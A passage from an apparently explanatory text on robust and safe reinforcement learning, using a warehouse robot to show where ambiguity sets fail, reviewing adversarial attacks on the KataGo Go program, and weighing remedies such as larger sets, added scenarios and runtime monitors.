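The robust guarantee covers only shifts within the ambiguity set. Under a shift outside it, the expected cost may stay within the budget, exceed it slightly or exceed it by a lot. Counterexamples show how large the excess can be and what causes it, but not how often such shifts happen.

### A robust choice that fails just beyond the edge

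Suppose a new floor could lengthen the warehouse robot's braking distance, and the designer plans for the worst case among increases of up to 20 per cent. A close-driving policy passes near the shelves and brakes just early enough to stop in time if the braking distance grows by 20 per cent. Passing people still cause a contact on 10 per cent of its trips. A wide-turning policy keeps further from the shelves but makes more turns, so a slippery floor adds contacts gradually.

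| Increase in braking distance | Contact probability, close-driving | Contact probability, wide-turning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 20% (edge of the set) | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 25% | 0.60 | 0.18 |

Training selects the wide-turning policy when it minimizes expected cost and the close-driving policy when it minimizes worst-case cost. If the braking distance grows by 25 per cent, the robust, close-driving policy touches something on 60 per cent of trips, while the wide-turning policy stays within the budget of 0.2.

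The optimization does not penalize the steep rise, because the rise lies outside the set. It may even favour a policy with such a rise. If driving close to the shelves saves time, the policy with the highest reward will keep only the margin that the set requires.

This outcome is possible but not typical. In the *RobustRLlib* comparison, robust algorithms still led on average at the strongest shifts, including some far beyond the range used for domain randomization. A designer can check for a steep rise by computing the worst-case cost at several radii beyond the chosen one. In the example, a single check at 25 per cent would have revealed it.

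### A crash that never occurred in training

A larger radius does not help if the ambiguity set excludes an outcome altogether. Suppose the robot moves to a building with an open loading dock, which the training building did not have. One trip in a hundred ends with the robot driving over the edge, at a cost of 100. The probability of an ordinary contact is still 0.1, so the true expected cost is

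$$0.1\times1+0.01\times100=1.1,$$

more than five times the budget. The nominal probability of a crash is zero, so its contributions to the Kullback-Leibler and chi-squared divergences are

$$0.01\log\frac{0.01}{0}=\infty\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{(0.01-0)^2}{0}=\infty.$$

No finite radius covers the new building. The table shows the result for sets of the sizes used earlier for the robot.

| Ambiguity set | Largest crash probability in the set | Worst expected cost |
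|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler, radius 0.044 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Chi-squared, radius 0.111 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wasserstein on the cost, radius 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| Wasserstein, crash at distance 1 from a safe state, radius 0.1 | 0.1 | 10.1 |
| True distribution in the new building | 0.01 | 1.1 |

The policy passes under three of the four sets. In the Wasserstein ball on the cost, a crash is 100 units away from a trip without contact, so a radius of 0.1 allows a crash probability of only $0.1/100=0.001$. A radius of 1 would include the true distribution but would also add 1 to every policy's worst-case cost, so no policy could meet the budget.

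If distance instead measures the gap between the robot's states, the edge of the dock may be only one unit from a place where the robot drives safely. The opponent can then move 10 per cent of trips over the edge, and the worst expected cost is $0.1\times100+0.1=10.1$. Even a robot that never touched a shelf would have a worst expected cost of 10, so no policy that drives this close to the edge can meet the budget.

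The divergence is infinite even when the new outcome is close to the old ones. Shen and colleagues illustrate this with two artificial patient populations whose age distributions differ only at 55 and 60. The divergence is infinite because one population includes an age the other lacks. In the robot example, swapping the two distributions makes the Kullback-Leibler divergence finite, at $0.9\log(0.9/0.89)\approx0.010$, but the designer can use the resulting ball only after listing a crash as a possible outcome and giving it a cost.

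The Wasserstein method of Shen and colleagues also needs this list, because it assumes a finite, known set of outcomes with known costs. One of its options for outcomes missing from the data is to assign them the highest possible cost. If nobody has thought of a loading dock, it won't be on the list, and the highest cost may be set far too low.

More trips in the training building would not have revealed the dock. Even where a crash is possible, it takes many trips to show that crashes are rare enough to meet the budget, because each one has such a high cost. After 1,000 trips without a crash, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the crash probability is still about 0.003 per trip. Crashes alone could then add 0.3 to the expected cost, which is over the budget.

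Including a dangerous state in the set may not be enough either, if the agent never visits it in training. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) proves this with a two-state, two-action problem and a total variation ball of radius $\rho$. The worst-case kernel leads to a bad state that the nominal kernel never reaches. An agent that learns by acting in the nominal environment therefore gets no data on what to do there, just as a robot that never got wedged in training cannot have learned whether to reverse or to turn. Over $K$ episodes, the agent's total shortfall from the best worst-case reward grows at least in proportion to $\rho K$, whatever algorithm it uses, so longer training does not reduce the average shortfall.

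### What a set over transition kernels leaves out

In Chi and colleagues' definition of a robust Markov decision process, only the transition kernel varies. Several common changes affect something else, so enlarging the ambiguity set's radius does not cover them.

Altered sensors change what the policy observes but not how the world responds to its actions. In *RobustRLlib*'s test of a camera-controlled robot, blur that altered the images by only 13 per cent cut the robot's performance by two-thirds. A change in brightness altered the same images about seven times as much and had almost no effect on performance.

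With a delay, the robot's next position depends on a command from several steps earlier, so the current state and action no longer determine the transition probabilities. A transition kernel can describe this only if the designer adds the pending commands to the state. Delay was so damaging to *RobustRLlib*'s hopping robot because a late command makes a balancing robot fall rather than move more slowly.

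A wrong cost function can hide a violation even when the kernel is right. If the designer had recorded the fall from the dock as an ordinary contact, the measured expected cost in the new building would be 0.11 instead of 1.1, and the policy would pass. *RobustRLlib* includes noisy and biased costs among its sources of shift, but its safety tests on the drawer task change the physics, actions and timing while leaving the cost correct. The claim that policies are unprotected against cost errors is therefore supported more by reasoning than by measured failures.

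A new policy can also reach states that the old one never visited. In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) describes how small errors take the policy off the expert's path, where it makes further errors that add up over time. The paper treats this separately from shifts caused by an uncertain environment. A robust decision process accounts for the states that a policy visits, but the nominal kernel in those states may have been estimated without any data from them. If that estimate is wrong, the ambiguity ball centred on it may not contain the true kernel.

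A less obvious omission from the ambiguity set is opponents who adapt to the policy. For a player, the opponent's replies are part of the transition kernel, because the same move leads to different positions against different opponents. A set with every legal reply would include all opponents, but no program can solve a game as large as Go exactly over that set. Training instead uses a limited collection of opponents, and a new opponent can look for weaknesses that none of them exploited.

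### Go programs that lost to newly trained opponents

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reported that a much weaker program could beat it. The attacker trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group. KataGo wrongly evaluated the ring as safe, and the attacker surrounded and captured it.

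The attacker won 97 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, and 72 per cent when it used ten million. Amateur players could easily beat the attacker. KataGo had been public since 2019, and professionals had used it to analyse their games, but the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of training games, and later a few tenths of a per cent, from positions that contained such rings. The retrained program defended well against the original attacker.

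In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against this version and found two ways to beat it. One was a variation on the ring. The other led KataGo to give away two stones, then used a rule against repeating an earlier position to stop it from recapturing. In February 2024 the developer added positions from both attacks to the training games. Another ring attacker beat the May 2024 version in more than half of games, even when KataGo searched deeply.

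The researchers also alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its success levelled off. The attacker then trained against the improved version. KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker in over 95 per cent of games, but it still often lost to attackers trained after the last round.

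KataGo's convolutional network evaluates positions from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker won 2.5 per cent of its games against the new program, and after further training it won most of them.

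| Defence | New attacker | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the program's | Search steps per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 13% | 65,536 | 27% |
| More positions added, May 2024 | Ring | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the same series | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
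| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, trained separately | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

The 467 per cent figure includes the computation used to train the original attacker. The further training against the transformer took less computation than the transformer program itself.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained ring attacker won only 4 per cent of games when the defended program used 4,096 search steps, and more training did not raise that rate. But the nine rounds seem to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play, since the final version lost 66 per cent of its games against the undefended version it started from.

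In a follow-up, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two types of network by placing transformer blocks between convolutional ones. They played 720 games from 24 recorded openings that already contained a ring. The original attacker succeeded in 24 per cent of games against the combined network and in 70 per cent against a purely convolutional one. They did not train a new attacker, so the result measures protection only against a known attack. In the earlier transformer test, the original attacker also had almost no success until it was trained further.

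None of these defences used an ambiguity set with a radius, and the attackers could practise against a frozen copy of the program. These win rates are more relevant where someone has a reason to make the robot fail and can study it first. They don't estimate how often a robot would fail in an ordinary warehouse, where hazards such as a slippery floor are not chosen to exploit its weaknesses.

The study also bears on how to measure distance. Human players saw the new ring attacks as slight variations on the old one, and an amateur could defend against all of them by capturing the small group inside the ring. The program's defense against the old attack did not carry over to the new ones in the same way. A set of positions that looks broad to a designer can therefore have gaps that leave the network vulnerable.

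### Four remedies and the knowledge they require

The designer can cover the loading dock with a larger set, such as a total variation or Wasserstein ball that includes crashes. A total variation ball of radius 0.01 is just large enough, but it adds 1 to the expected cost of almost any policy, which makes the task infeasible, as in the earlier example of slips over 50 steps. Reducing the harm works better. If barriers and a speed limiter cut the cost of the worst accident from 100 to 5, the same ball gives a worst case of $0.1+0.01\times5=0.15$, and the policy passes.

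To get this protection, the designer has to know upper limits on the harm and on how much probability can shift. The designer can often get the limit on harm from engineering, but can't get either limit from the old building's records. With both limits, the policy is protected against every accident within them, including kinds nobody has identified.

A better metric can separate dangerous policies from safe ones. Suppose the fast route passes 1 metre from the edge of the dock and a longer route stays 100 metres away. With a radius of 0.1 metres, crashes can add 10 to the expected cost of the fast route but only 0.1 to that of the longer one. If the longer route has a contact probability of 0.05, its worst-case expected cost is 0.15, excluding any extra contacts with shelves.

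To use this metric, the designer needs a map that includes the dock and must know how the robot could get there. If a ramp leads down to the dock from the distant aisle, a robot with failed brakes could roll the 100 metres, and straight-line distance would make that accident look much less likely than it is. The metric still helps with hazards whose location and physical causes the designer understands.

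Adding scenarios changes the nominal distribution. If the designer puts the dock into the simulator and gives a crash a probability of 0.0001, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the true distribution from the nominal one falls from infinity to about 0.036. The ball of radius 0.044 now contains the true distribution, and the policy correctly fails the test. The chi-squared divergence is still about 0.98, far outside that ball's radius of 0.111. With a nominal crash probability of 0.001, the chi-squared divergence would be 0.081, which is within the radius.

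Scenarios also let the agent practise in states it would otherwise never reach. For example, starting some simulated runs with the robot wedged gives it data on how to get free. But someone has to think of each hazard first. In the simulation tests, randomizing a pole's mass gave no protection against a change in its length, and the positions added to KataGo's training stopped the old attack but not new ones.

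Known hazards are still worth adding to the ambiguity set. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation. Over their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them. They suggest faster ways of generating varied attacks, and defences that keep updating while the program is in use.

A runtime monitor checks the robot during use and switches it to a fallback, such as stopping, when it detects a problem. Suppose the monitor catches nine out of ten trips that would end in a crash at the dock. The crash probability falls to 0.001 and the expected cost to 0.2, which just meets the budget. If the monitor also raises an alarm on 5 per cent of other trips, a thousand trips will produce about 50 false alarms and nine real ones.

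The designer can measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary trips from the training building, but cannot use those trips to check whether the monitor would catch nine out of ten approaches to a dock, because they contain none. A monitor that looks for anything unusual also needs a suitable measure of what is unusual. In the camera test, an alarm based on how much the image had changed would have reacted more strongly to the harmless brightness than to the damaging blur. A sensor that detects missing floor avoids this problem, but only for drops. The shield in the diabetes simulator had a similar limit, since its guarantee depended on accurate forecasts for the new patient.

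A controller can also correct deviations continuously instead of waiting for an alarm. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan combine such a controller with robust training for a simulated drone:

1. A predictor calculates where the drone should be and compares this with its measured position.
2. The controller attributes the difference to unknown forces, smooths the estimate and adjusts the motors to cancel them.
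3. A theorem from earlier work bounds the Wasserstein distance between the drone's actual and nominal distributions by a number $\rho$.
4. Training uses $\rho$, plus an allowance for random noise, as the radius of a ball around the expert's path. The policy learns to imitate the expert under the worst distribution in that ball.

The controller limits how far conditions can move the drone, so the designer no longer has to guess that distance. But the designer has to know the basic dynamics and assume that the unknown forces vary smoothly and act where the motors can counter them. These conditions may hold for a steady wind but not for a broken motor. Training also has to extrapolate the expert's actions to states near the recorded path, and the extrapolation becomes less reliable further from that path.

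A fallback also has to be safe when the robot needs it. A warehouse robot can usually stop where it is, although stopping on a ramp or in front of a forklift may cause an accident. A drone can't switch off its motors in the air, so it needs enough power and control to reach a landing place, and the designer has to test that manoeuvre under the faults that would trigger it.
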